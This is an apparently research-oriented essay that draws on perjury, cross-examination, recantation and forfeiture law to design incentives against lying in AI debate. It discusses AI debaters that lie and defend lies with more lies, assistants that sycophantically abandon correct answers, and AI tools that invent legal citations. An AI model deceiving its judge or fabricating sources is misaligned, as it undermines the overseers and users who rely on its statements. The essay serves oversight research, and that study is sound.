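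The researchers also proposed an untested version for people. Each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If one side suspects that the other has changed its story, the accused debater's partner returns, reads only the early part of the debate and answers the same question. The accuser's partner then sees both answers and wins the debate by identifying which one came from the accused debater's partner. A reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time. A dishonest team with less than a 50% chance of winning should therefore accuse the other side immediately, even if a wrong guess loses the debate.

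One commenter was more hopeful about training two debaters that both lie. The opponent will tend to catch the more blatant liar first, so each may gain by lying less. This works only if judges punish lies about minor points, and a cornered debater will probably say the point is irrelevant.

### Declaring the lie in advance

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran an early toy test of commitment, a game in which players revealed genuine pixels of a digit to an image classifier. If the liar didn't have to declare a digit in advance, it won when the classifier ended up preferring any wrong digit. A liar that had to declare one won only if the classifier preferred that digit to the true one. It could still declare whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best, so it lost only the freedom to choose after seeing the pixels.

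The table shows how often the honest player won.

| Pixels revealed | First player | Liar could change digit | Liar declared digit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit in advance helped the honest player most when the liar played last. A liar who hadn't committed could use the final pixel to support whichever wrong digit was closest to winning. With four pixels, going first lowered the honest player's win rate by 17 percentage points without the commitment but by only 3 with it.

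The lies that still succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player couldn't point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink. Even after a liar commits to a claim, then, the opponent needs a way to show evidence against it.

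### Fixing a witness's story

A lawyer can't question a saved copy of a witness, but courts have other ways to stop a story from changing.

A leading question, such as "You left the bar at eleven, didn't you?", suggests its own answer. An open question about the evening would let the witness choose what to talk about. American courts generally allow leading questions in cross-examination but restrict them when lawyers question their own witnesses.

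Lawyers can also question a witness under oath before the trial, in a deposition. If the witness tells a different story at trial, the lawyer can read out the earlier answer. Lawyers can use other earlier statements in the same way, such as what Melvin Porter told the police. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a jury can treat an inconsistent statement as evidence of what happened if the witness made it under oath at a hearing or deposition. The jury can usually consider an unsworn inconsistent statement only as a reason to doubt the witness's credibility.

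A deposition is less powerful than a saved copy of the debater. The lawyer has to guess in advance which details will matter, whereas Bob can see how the debate goes before he questions the earlier Alice. The witness also remembers the deposition and can prepare to explain away the answers. In federal civil cases, a witness who asks to review the transcript has 30 days to submit changes and the reasons for them, and can change even the substance of an answer.

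Keeping witnesses apart is the closest courtroom equivalent to questioning separate copies of an AI. In the story of Susanna, which Catholic and Orthodox Bibles include in the Book of Daniel, two elders falsely claim to have seen her commit adultery under a tree. Daniel questions them separately and asks each what kind of tree it was. One says a mastic and the other an oak, so the crowd realises they are lying. In American federal courts, either side can have witnesses kept out of the courtroom so that they don't hear each other's testimony, although the parties may stay.

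The elders could have avoided being caught by agreeing on the tree beforehand, and two honest witnesses might well remember the tree differently. Copies of an honest debater all have the same information, so they have less reason to disagree than two people do. A contradiction between copies of a debater should therefore be stronger evidence of lying than one between two witnesses.

### A true answer to a different question

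Samuel Bronston was a film producer whose company had 37 foreign bank accounts in 1962. When the company later sought an arrangement with its creditors, a lawyer for one of them questioned him under oath. Bronston said that he had no Swiss bank accounts. The lawyer asked if he had ever had any. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months, and the lawyer went on to the next subject. Both answers were true, but Bronston had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had moved more than $180,000 through it.

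The Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's perjury conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Chief Justice Burger accepted that Bronston might have meant his answer to mislead, but the perjury statute covers witnesses who state something they believe is false, and Bronston had only implied something false. Burger wrote that the questioner must "pin the witness down to the specific object of the questioner's inquiry", which one more question would have done in this case.

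Burger also had practical reasons. Honest witnesses under pressure sometimes give answers that miss the question, and a jury would have to guess which witnesses did so on purpose. Fear of prosecution might also discourage people from testifying. He cited Montesquieu's explanation of why France punished perjury with death and England only with the pillory. The accused in England could call his own witnesses, so a false witness was less dangerous there.

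The weakness in this reasoning is that the lawyer may not notice the evasion. Burger acknowledged that a questioner might take such an answer as a denial, since competent witnesses don't usually answer with irrelevant facts. He thought the mismatch between question and answer should itself alert the lawyer, but in Bronston's case it didn't.

The ruling doesn't protect every technicality. The trial judge had given the jury the example of someone who enters a store 50 times in a day but says five when asked how many times. Burger doubted that this answer was even technically true, because the question asked for a number and the answer understated it.

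The Court ruled similarly in a more recent case about statements to a federal banking agency. Patrick Thompson had taken out three loans totalling $219,000 from one bank but told the agency that he had borrowed $110,000 (Roberts, *Thompson v. United States*, 2025). The justices held 9–0 that the law he was charged under doesn't cover statements that are misleading but not false (SCOTUSblog, *Thompson v. United States*, 2025). They sent his case back to the lower court.

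Burger noted that fraud law is stricter than perjury law about true but misleading statements, because a seller chooses what to say, while lawyers largely control what a witness talks about. An AI debater also chooses what to say in its main argument, which supports extending the caught-lie rule to misleading statements. The answers of saved copies are more like testimony. If one copy answers evasively, as Bronston did, Bob can ask another copy a more precise question.

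### Effects on honest witnesses

Justice White's description of cross-examination as the greatest "legal engine" for discovering truth comes from John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law. He had no experiments to support it and conceded that a skilful lawyer could make the truth look false. Courts have still relied on the idea. In *Watkins v. Sowders* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that judges don't always have to examine a disputed eyewitness identification without the jury present, partly because cross-examination can reveal the identification's weaknesses.

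Researchers can test this by staging an event, so that they know which answers are right. Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne (2003) took five- and six-year-olds on a visit to a police station and later questioned them in the style of a cross-examination. Of the children, 85% changed at least one of their earlier answers, and a third changed all of them. They abandoned correct answers as well as incorrect ones. *Disorder in the courtroom* (2016), a review of research on child witnesses, points out that many courts had let children testify from behind a screen or by video link, but cross-examination had not changed.

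Adults make such errors too. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Tim Valentine and Katie Maras showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some watched in pairs and discussed it afterwards, without knowing that their partner had seen a slightly different version. Cross-examination made the students' accounts less accurate.

How much cross-examination harms a witness's accuracy depends on how lawyers conduct it. Wade and Spearing (2022), in *The effect of cross-examination style questions on adult eyewitness accuracy*, found that the effect varied with the type of question and the witness's confidence. In Wheatcroft and Ellison's *Evidence in Court*, 60 people watched a crime event and then faced cross-examination. Those who had learned beforehand what kinds of question to expect answered more accurately. Preparation might help a liar just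 as much, but the experiment didn't test this.

These witnesses were all trying to tell the truth, so the experiments measure how much cross-examination harms honest testimony, not how many liars it exposes. Wigmore could still be right that it exposes more lies than any alternative. But a contradiction is good evidence of lying only if honest witnesses rarely contradict themselves. Otherwise, as with demeanour, the judge could end up punishing mostly honest people. Suppose a quarter of witnesses lie, and harsh questioning leads 80% of the liars and 40% of the honest witnesses to contradict themselves. Then 60% of the witnesses who contradict themselves are honest.

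AI debaters may have a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that the AI assistants of the time often abandoned correct answers when a user asked if they were sure. Saved copies of an honest debater might give in to a leading question in the same way. Debate designers could forbid leading questions, or show the judge all ten answers instead of letting the questioner choose one. If nine copies agree and one doesn't, the odd answer is probably a slip, but a five-to-five split suggests that the debater never settled on a meaning.

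## What happens to witnesses and lawyers who are caught

A witness discredited in cross-examination usually loses only the jury's trust. To punish the lie, a prosecutor has to charge the witness and win a second case, which is much harder than persuading a jury to disbelieve someone.

### What a perjury prosecutor must prove

The main federal perjury law is section 1621 of title 18, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Perjury generally* and carries up to five years in prison. The prosecutor must prove four things:

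- The witness was under oath, or signed a declaration under penalty of perjury.
- The witness did not believe the statement.
- The statement was material, meaning that it could have influenced the decision.
- The witness made it wilfully, and not out of confusion or poor memory.

In a civil case, a jury can reject a witness's account because the other side's is slightly more likely, but to convict someone of perjury, it must find all four elements proved beyond a reasonable doubt. A true answer isn't perjury, however misleading it is, which is why the Supreme Court overturned Bronston's conviction.

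Courts also apply a two-witness rule to section 1621, so one person's word that the statement was false isn't enough without a second witness or independent evidence. Under section 13 of the English *Perjury Act 1911*, a court likewise can't convict solely on one witness's evidence that a statement was false. The English offence covers a sworn witness who wilfully makes a material statement that he knows is false or doesn't believe. According to *Perjury*, a solicitor's guide by Husnu, the maximum sentence is seven years and only the Crown Court, which handles serious crimes, can try the offence.

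The two-witness rule protects an honest witness from a single enemy who contradicts him, but it also protects a liar who testifies about something only he and his victim saw. Sherman Townsend knew he hadn't run from the burgled house, but his word alone could not have convicted the man who said he had of perjury.

In 1970, Congress added section 1623, which covers false statements in federal courts and before grand juries, the panels that decide whether to bring serious charges. This section drops the two-witness rule and requires the prosecutor to prove only that the witness lied knowingly (Congressional Research Service, 2014). If a witness makes two sworn statements that can't both be true, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove which is false.

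The witness can still answer that he believed each statement when he made it, as Melvin Porter did.

### Taking the lie back

Section 1623 also lets some witnesses escape prosecution by admitting the lie. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Comparison Of Perjury Statutes*, an archived guide for prosecutors, the witness has to admit clearly, during the same proceeding, that the earlier statement was false, and asking to clarify it isn't enough. In most federal courts that have ruled on the question, the admission also has to come before the lie has substantially affected the proceeding and before it has become obvious that the lie will be exposed. The statute joins these last two conditions with "or", and the Eighth Circuit requires only one of them.

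The stricter reading deters lying better because a witness has to give up the lie while it might still work. Under the Eighth Circuit's reading, he could wait to confess until the other side's lawyer produced a photograph exposing the lie, as long as it hadn't yet affected the case.

Recantation isn't a complete defence under section 1621, where it matters only as evidence that the witness never meant to lie. Under the Justice Department guide, prosecutors also needn't mention recantation, even when they warn a witness about the penalties for perjury, and a witness who has never heard of the defence has no reason to use it. But the guide does advise prosecutors to let a witness who asks in time return to the grand jury to correct false testimony.

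### How often prosecutors bring charges

TRAC's *False declarations before grand jury or court*, from a Syracuse University centre that compiles federal enforcement records, lists two prosecutions under section 1623 in the first six months of fiscal year 2026, up to March. The count is unofficial and leaves out section 1621 and all state prosecutions. TRAC also generally classifies cases by their lead charge, so it may miss perjury charges that prosecutors add to more serious ones. Even so, two is very few for federal trial courts, which receive roughly 300,000 civil cases and more than 60,000 criminal defendants a year. Most of those cases end without a trial, but many still involve sworn declarations or depositions.

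At that pace, prosecutors would bring four cases a year. If 1,000 people a year lied under oath in federal court, a number chosen only for illustration, each would face a 0.4% chance of prosecution under section 1623. Even if every prosecution ended in the maximum sentence, a liar's expected punishment would be about a week in prison. If more people lied, the expected punishment would be even smaller.

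England and Wales have no comparably simple figure. The headline numbers in the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Justice Statistics, December 2025* don't list perjury separately. They show that prosecutors brought 1.36 million defendants before magistrates' courts in 2025 for offences of all kinds, which indicates only how much other work prosecutors have.

Prosecutors are reluctant largely because perjury is hard to prove, but they also have reasons not to charge a lie they could prove. A lie in a private lawsuit mainly hurts the other party, who can't bring federal charges. If the lie failed, the case may already have ended correctly, and a second trial would be an expensive way to punish an attempt. Prosecutors also depend on police officers and informants as witnesses. Charging one of them with perjury might force prosecutors to admit that they had won convictions with that person's testimony.

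If prosecutors routinely charged witnesses on the losing side, they would also charge some honest people whom the jury didn't believe. As Burger warned in Bronston's case, fear of prosecution can keep people from testifying.

### Penalties without a perjury trial

Courts can punish convicted defendants for lying on the stand without a separate prosecution. In *United States v. Dunnigan* (1993), a defendant charged with conspiring to distribute cocaine testified and denied everything that five prosecution witnesses had said about her. After the jury convicted her, the judge found that she had lied and lengthened her sentence. The Supreme Court unanimously approved. The federal sentencing guidelines set the increase at two levels, which typically lengthens the recommended prison term by about a quarter.

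This penalty is far easier to impose than a perjury conviction, because the judge has already heard the testimony and needs to find only that the defendant more likely than not committed perjury. A convicted defendant may have been confused or mistaken rather than lying, so the Court requires the judge to make findings on the elements of perjury instead of inferring them from the guilty verdict.

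A defendant facing four years in prison might expect five if she lies and the jury still convicts her. If honest testimony gives her a 20% chance of acquittal, she can expect 3.2 years in prison on average. Lying lowers that average only if it raises her chance of acquittal above 36%, so the extra year deters only the less convincing lies. Courts also can't impose it on the most successful liars, because a defendant who is acquitted has no sentence to lengthen.

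The victims of false testimony usually can't punish the witness either. In *Briscoe v. LaHue* (1983), a man convicted of burglary sued a police officer who had testified that a partial thumbprint linked him to the crime. The man said the testimony was false and that experts considered the print too incomplete to be useful. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that witnesses, including police officers, are immune from such claims for damages even if they lied.

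The majority worried that people who feared a lawsuit would avoid testifying or shade their testimony to favour whoever was likely to sue. Damages would also target liars poorly, since losing parties would sue honest witnesses too. The majority pointed out that a lying witness can still be prosecuted, but this is a weak substitute for damages because prosecutors bring so few perjury cases.

### Judgments won with false testimony

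A party may not care that its witness risks prison if it can keep what it won. In *United States v. Throckmorton* (1878), the government tried to undo a decision about land in California, arguing that the winner had relied on a forged grant and false testimony. The Supreme Court refused. It said that a court could set aside a judgment for fraud that had kept the loser from presenting a case, such as a false promise to settle, but not for a forged document or perjury on a question the parties had already contested at trial.

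Lawyers call these extrinsic and intrinsic fraud. Courts treat them differently because, in intrinsic fraud, the losing side had its chance to expose the lie. If that side could get a second trial by alleging perjury, the winner of that trial might face the same allegation, and the dispute might never end.

The modern federal rule on civil judgments makes it easier to reopen a judgment, but only for a short time. Rule 60(b)(3) lets a judge reopen one won through an opposing party's fraud of either kind, if the loser asks within a reasonable time and no more than a year after the judgment. Rule 60 also preserves two ways to challenge a judgment without that deadline. The loser can bring a separate lawsuit, but the Supreme Court has limited this to grave miscarriages of justice. Judges can also set aside a judgment for "fraud on the court", which usually means bribing a judge or a scheme involving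 lawyers, and rarely covers one witness's perjury alone.

In *Hazel-Atlas Glass Co. v. Hartford-Empire Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court threw out a patent judgment that Hartford had won twelve years earlier, because the company had deceived the appeals court. Hartford's lawyers and officials had arranged for an article praising its glassmaking machine to appear under a union leader's name. They then cited the article as independent evidence, and the appeals court relied on it in ruling for Hartford.

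A deadline for challenging a judgment lowers a liar's risk of losing what he won. If 30% of lies eventually come out but only 5% come out in time to change the result, that risk is 5%. English law is more favorable to victims. In *Takhar v Gracefield Developments* (2019), a woman had lost a property dispute partly because of a document that appeared to bear her signature. A handwriting expert later concluded that someone had copied the signature from another document. The UK Supreme Court let her challenge the judgment for fraud even though she could have looked harder for the evidence before the first trial.

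### Lies that prosecutors leave uncorrected

Criminal convictions are easier to reopen if the prosecutor knew a witness was lying. George Hamer, the main prosecution witness at Henry Napue's murder trial, was already serving 199 years for the same murder. A prosecutor had promised to recommend a shorter sentence if he testified. When the prosecutor asked him in court whether anyone had promised him anything, Hamer said no, and the prosecutor did not correct him. In *Napue v. Illinois* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a prosecutor must correct testimony he knows is false, even if he didn't ask for the lie and even if it concerns only the witness's credibility.

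The rule addresses lies that the opponent can't expose. Napue's lawyer couldn't have known about a private promise, but the prosecutor did, so the law makes the side that benefits from the lie responsible for exposing it.

The Supreme Court applied the rule in a death penalty case, *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025). Justin Sneed had beaten a motel owner to death in 1997, and he avoided execution by testifying that Richard Glossip had offered him money to do it. At Glossip's second trial, Sneed said that he had never seen a psychiatrist and had received lithium after asking for cold medicine. In fact, a jail psychiatrist had prescribed it for bipolar disorder. Notes the state handed over almost two decades later suggested the prosecutor knew about the psychiatrist.

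Oklahoma's attorney general agreed that the conviction couldn't stand, but the state's highest criminal court upheld it. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Sneed was the only direct witness to the alleged plot, so the jury's verdict on Glossip depended on whether it believed him. A jury that caught Sneed lying about the psychiatrist might have doubted his account of the murder too. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought the notes were too ambiguous to prove what the prosecutor knew and pointed out that the defence already had a report mentioning the lithium.

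The remedy in these cases is a new trial, often many years later and with a different prosecutor, so it does little to deter the one who stayed silent. Under *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), a defendant can't sue a prosecutor for damages, even for knowingly using false testimony. Criminal charges and professional discipline are possible but rare.

### A lawyer's duty to correct

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which most states follow closely, places a similar duty on every lawyer. A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and must correct any important one she made earlier. She also may not offer evidence she knows is false. If she learns before the case ends that her client or witness lied about something important, she must take reasonable steps to correct the lie. That can include telling the judge, even if she learned the truth in confidence.

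A lawyer can make exposure close to certain by warning a client that he will report a planned lie to the court. In *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986), Whiteside, who was charged with murder, told his lawyer that he had not seen a gun in the victim's hand. Before the trial, he decided to say that he had seen "something metallic". The lawyer warned that he would tell the court if Whiteside said this. Despite his strong motive to lie, Whiteside testified truthfully, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court held that the lawyer had acted properly.

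The duty depends on actual knowledge, though, and a lawyer can avoid gaining it. If she suspects that a client is inventing an alibi, she may decide not to ask the question that would confirm it. A strict duty may also lead clients to deceive their own lawyers from the start, and a lawyer who doesn't know about a lie can't correct it.

### Withdrawing a false filing

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 covers lawyers' written court filings. By signing a filing, a lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims are supported by evidence or probably will be. An opponent who thinks she has broken the rule must send her his request for sanctions before he files it. If she withdraws or corrects her filing within 21 days, he can't file the request.

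To illustrate the effect of that grace period, suppose a false claim brings its author $20,000 in a settlement if nobody notices it, the chance that someone notices is 50%, and the penalty is $30,000.

| Treatment of a false claim | Average result for the liar |
|---|---|
| No chance to withdraw | −$5,000 |
| Free withdrawal | +$10,000 |
| Free withdrawal, unless the judge notices first, as in half of the caught cases | +$2,500 |

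If a liar can withdraw a lie without penalty, they keep the gain when nobody notices and lose nothing when the opponent does. A higher exposure rate reduces the average gain from lying but doesn't eliminate it unless exposure is certain. A heavier penalty makes no difference because the liar can escape it by withdrawing. The recantation rule avoids this weakness by requiring the witness to confess before exposure seems imminent.

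Being able to withdraw a filing doesn't fully protect a lawyer. The judge may notice the problem first, and the 21-day period doesn't apply when a judge raises it herself. A lawyer who knowingly lied has also broken Rule 3.3, and withdrawing the filing doesn't undo the violation. She has also shown her opponent that she can't be trusted, which will hurt her in the rest of the case.

There are good reasons for the grace period, which Rule 11 lacked before 1993. The committee that rewrote the rule noted that lawyers had hesitated to abandon doubtful claims because doing so might look like an admission. Some lawyers had also used requests for sanctions as a tactic, so courts spent time on fights about lawyers' conduct instead of the dispute. Most bad filings are mistakes or overreach, and withdrawing them early saves everyone money.

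AI debate has the same trade-off. Under the caught-lie rule, Alice loses if she admits a lie, so she has to defend it with more lies. Letting her withdraw it without penalty would remove the need for more lies, but she could then try one lie after another and drop each one that Bob refuted. A smaller penalty for a prompt confession than for a lie she keeps defending would give her a reason to stop while still penalizing the first lie. In the example above, a withdrawal penalty of more than $20,000 but less than the full $30,000 would do both.

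### Citations to cases that don't exist

Invented citations are the easiest falsehoods in court to expose, so if the threat of exposure deters any falsehood there, it should deter these. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and generative AI tools sometimes make decisions up. An opponent usually needs only a few minutes in a legal database to find that a case doesn't exist. The judge can repeat the search and name the lawyer in a public ruling.

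The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it had 2,203 by 19 October, 1,264 of them from 2026. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026), a separate British tracker, includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

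*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) is the best-known case of lawyers caught using fake citations from AI. Two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When their opponent and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Penalties since then have varied widely. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 entries involving American lawyers in Charlotin's database. Of these, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 a payment, while more than half recorded neither. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case. These amounts can include the other side's legal fees.

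Other countries have been fairly lenient too. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that 77% of the 250 Canadian proceedings one legal publisher reviewed ended in a warning or no recorded sanction. An expert cited in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called that costs award the highest in the country. In England, the High Court warned in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) that citing fake cases could amount to contempt of court. It found one barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but referred her to her regulator instead.

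Some judges have gone much further. In *Flycatcher v. Affable* (2026), a lawyer in New York filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. When the judge questioned him about them, he included another false citation in his response, and then another in a proposed reply. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he had run his brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. The judge found bad faith and entered judgment against his client. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,878 in fees and costs.

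Several courts have tied the penalty to how the lawyer responded after being caught. According to Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit fined one lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said they might have received a lighter penalty if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first tried to correct their filing. The judge in *Couvrette* found that deleting the fake cases while leaving in the legal claims those cases were cited to support was a cover-up.

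### Finding the fakes

Opponents can miss fake citations even when they are easy to check. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were invented, and fined him $10,000. It refused to award anything to the other side, whose lawyers apparently hadn't noticed until the court raised the problem. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often point out the fakes, but judges sometimes find them first. One Texas judge complained that her busy court had few resources for this work.

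A real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point is harder to catch, because someone has to read it. Demir puts 933 of the 2,203 matters in this group. AI tools seem prone to this kind of error. Demir gave six language models passages from court opinions and asked which of several rulings the court had cited. When the list omitted the right ruling but included "none of these", the models still picked a wrong ruling 38% to 86% of the time.

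Software can help find errors, but it also flags passages that have none. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents search for them. An agent using GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged contained one. The researchers put errors in half of the excerpts. Ordinary briefs probably contain fewer, so a larger share of flags would be false.

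Many false alarms came from genuine cases missing from a free database. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of citations to these cases, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. People without a subscription to a commercial database also can't easily tell an obscure case from an invented one. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where a free public database covers courts across the country.

### What the rising count shows

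Vaquill's count of entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. This increase might seem to prove that public exposure doesn't deter. Liu and colleagues take the growth in such filings as evidence against the hope that well-publicised sanctions would make people careful.

The number of cases involving fake citations can't show whether sanctions deter lawyers from filing them, because it also rises when more lawyers use AI. If ten times as many lawyers draft with AI and sanctions halve the share who file fakes, the number of cases still rises fivefold. Judges and opponents have probably also become better at spotting fakes, which would raise the count even if the number of fakes stayed the same. Newer models may raise it further. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting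 tasks. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. The newer models also included more citations in each document.

Most of these filings also aren't lies in the sense used here. A lawyer who wants to deceive a judge has little reason to cite a nonexistent case, because anyone can look it up. A misleading summary of a real case would be much safer. Carelessness is a better explanation, and in some filings there is little doubt about it. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes a New York case in which a filing still contained the chatbot's sentence introducing "a revised and more coherent version of the text".

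A penalty can make people more careful, but only if they know they are taking a risk. People without lawyers account for 885 of the American entries, by Vaquill's count, and many have probably never heard of the sanctions. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state judges have not imposed large fines on such litigants.

Lawyers have less excuse, but fines alone may not make checking worthwhile. Checking a brief might take two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600. If an unchecked brief has a 30% chance of containing a fake, someone notices half the time, and 27% of those cases lead to a $3,000 payment, the average cost of not checking is about $120. The first two probabilities are guesses, and a few very large awards would raise the average. Suspension and public embarrassment probably worry most lawyers more than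 the money does.

Lawyers who file fake citations often lie later, when the judge asks what happened. The *Mata* lawyers vouched for opinions they couldn't find. A Colorado lawyer in *People v. Crabill* (2023) learned before a hearing that his citations were fake, didn't tell the judge, and then falsely blamed an intern. These lawyers lied when someone was already checking, so the risk of exposure was unusually high. Panic may explain this better than calculation. Charlotin's database could show how often lawyers confess when questioned, but it would miss anyone who lied successfully.

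It also misses every fake that nobody noticed or that an opponent noticed but no judge discussed. As with false testimony, researchers would need a random sample, in this case of filings from before and after a well-publicised penalty. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested could screen the filings first, but a person would then have to look up each case the agents flagged.

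## Rules under which one proven lie loses the whole case

Most of these penalties don't change the outcome of the underlying case. A witness can go to prison for perjury while the party who called him keeps the judgment. Under a forfeiture rule, a party can lose its whole claim, including the honest part, because of one proven lie. Forfeiture rules are the closest legal equivalent to the caught-lie rule in AI debate.

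### "False in one thing, false in everything"

English lawyers were using the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* by the seventeenth century. Its strict form requires jurors who find that a witness deliberately lied about one important fact to ignore everything else the witness said. In *The Santissima Trinidad* (1822), Justice Joseph Story of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that courts were bound to apply the maxim to a false statement about something the speaker could hardly have mistaken. He allowed for discrepancies on minor points, where an honest person might easily slip.

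Many American courts now let jurors reason this way but don't require it. Under New York's standard instruction, jurors who find that a witness intentionally testified falsely about a material fact may disregard all of the testimony or only the untruthful part. Wigmore, the scholar who praised cross-examination, thought even a permissive instruction was worthless, because jurors can disbelieve a witness without permission. He also thought the maxim was bad psychology, since someone who lies about one thing may well tell the truth about the next.

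People often lie for reasons that have little to do with the main question. In the UK Supreme Court's *Versloot Dredging BV and another v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016), Lord Hughes gives the example of a householder who really was burgled but lies about where he was that night to avoid embarrassment at home.

Suppose a juror thinks a burglary claim is equally likely to be genuine or invented. If 20% of people with genuine claims lie about some side matter, compared with 50% of people with invented ones, learning of such a lie should lower the juror's confidence in the claim from 50% to 29%. The lie is evidence against the claimant, but a strict rule would treat his whole account as worthless. The rule can also hurt someone who didn't lie, such as a car crash victim whose case depends on a bystander who described the crash accurately but lied about why he was in the street.

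English criminal courts go further in the other direction by requiring the judge, when a defendant may have lied, to warn the jury that people sometimes lie to support a just cause. Lord Toulson, another of the *Versloot* judges, thought innocent defendants who lied to improve a good case were probably the most likely to be wrongly convicted, though he gave no figures.

Even the strict form of the maxim removes only one witness's testimony, so a party with other evidence can still win.

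### Injury claims before 2015

In 2003, a man named Summers fell from a stacker truck at work and broke bones in his hand and heel. His employer was liable for the accident. He claimed £838,616, saying that he was in constant pain, needed crutches outside and could not work. On two occasions, the defence secretly filmed him leaving home without crutches, using them to enter and leave a medical expert's premises, and returning home without them. His wife's diary appeared to show him working and playing football. The trial judge found that he had been fit for work since June 2007 and put his damages at £88,716.76.

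In the UK Supreme Court case *Fairclough Homes Limited v Summers* (2012), the employer's insurers wanted the whole claim thrown out. The justices held that a court could do this even after a trial, but only in very exceptional circumstances. One possible example was a massive attempt to deceive the court by someone whose genuine claim was very small. A London county court threw out such a claim a few months later, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *The strike out jurisdiction lives on* (2013).

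Summers kept his award. The justices rejected the argument that only losing the whole case would deter people like him. They reasoned that judges can also disbelieve a liar's other evidence, make him pay legal costs, reduce the interest on his damages, or imprison him for contempt of court.

His case partly supports this argument. The trial judge refused to draw any inference in his favour, so lying probably reduced his damages. After deductions for an earlier payment and about £63,000 in state benefits, he was unlikely to receive much. But the judge also refused permission for contempt proceedings, and prosecutors decided that charging him wasn't in the public interest. The justices thought permission would probably have been granted if the insurers hadn't been determined to fight a test case.

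A claimant who keeps the honest part of a claim after being caught, and faces no other penalty, loses nothing by lying. Summers would have received £88,717 if caught and up to £838,616 if not, so unless he was certain to be caught, he could expect more money from lying than from honesty.

### Fundamental dishonesty

Parliament changed the rule for England and Wales in section 57 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* (2015). DWF's *Ten Years of Section 57* (2025), by a law firm that acts for insurers, describes the section as a response to *Summers* and to insurers' evidence that up to 8% of road traffic claims were dishonest. A court applies it as follows:

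1. The court finds that the claimant is entitled to damages for a personal injury.
2. The defendant asks the court to dismiss the claim.
3. The court decides whether the claimant was more likely than not "fundamentally dishonest" about the claim.
4. If so, it must dismiss the whole claim, including any part about which the claimant was honest, unless dismissal would cause the claimant substantial injustice.

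Section 57 also covers dishonesty about another person's claim from the same incident. In *Ul-Haq v Shah* (2009), a couple with minor whiplash injuries supported a false claim that the husband's mother had been in the car too. The Court of Appeal let the couple keep their damages. Under the section, a court that found them fundamentally dishonest would normally have to dismiss their claims.

The court also records what the honest part was worth and deducts it from the costs the claimant must pay the defendant. If Summers had lost his £88,717 under section 57 and owed £100,000 in costs, he would have paid £11,283, the same net loss as if he had kept the damages and paid the costs in full. A court that later sentences the claimant for a crime or contempt over the same dishonesty must take the dismissal into account.

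Forfeiture gives a claimant something to lose, but how well it deters depends on how much of the claim is honest. The deterrence condition given earlier applies to sums of money as well as chances of winning. A claimant who inflates £100,000 of real losses to £120,000 is deterred if the exposure rate is above 17%. If Summers had expected a successful lie to bring him the whole £838,616, only an exposure rate above 89% would have deterred him. That figure is probably too high, because defendants rarely pay an inflated claim in full. After seeing the video evidence, Summers offered to settle for £150,000. If he had expected the lie to bring him only that much in total, a rate above 41% would have deterred him.

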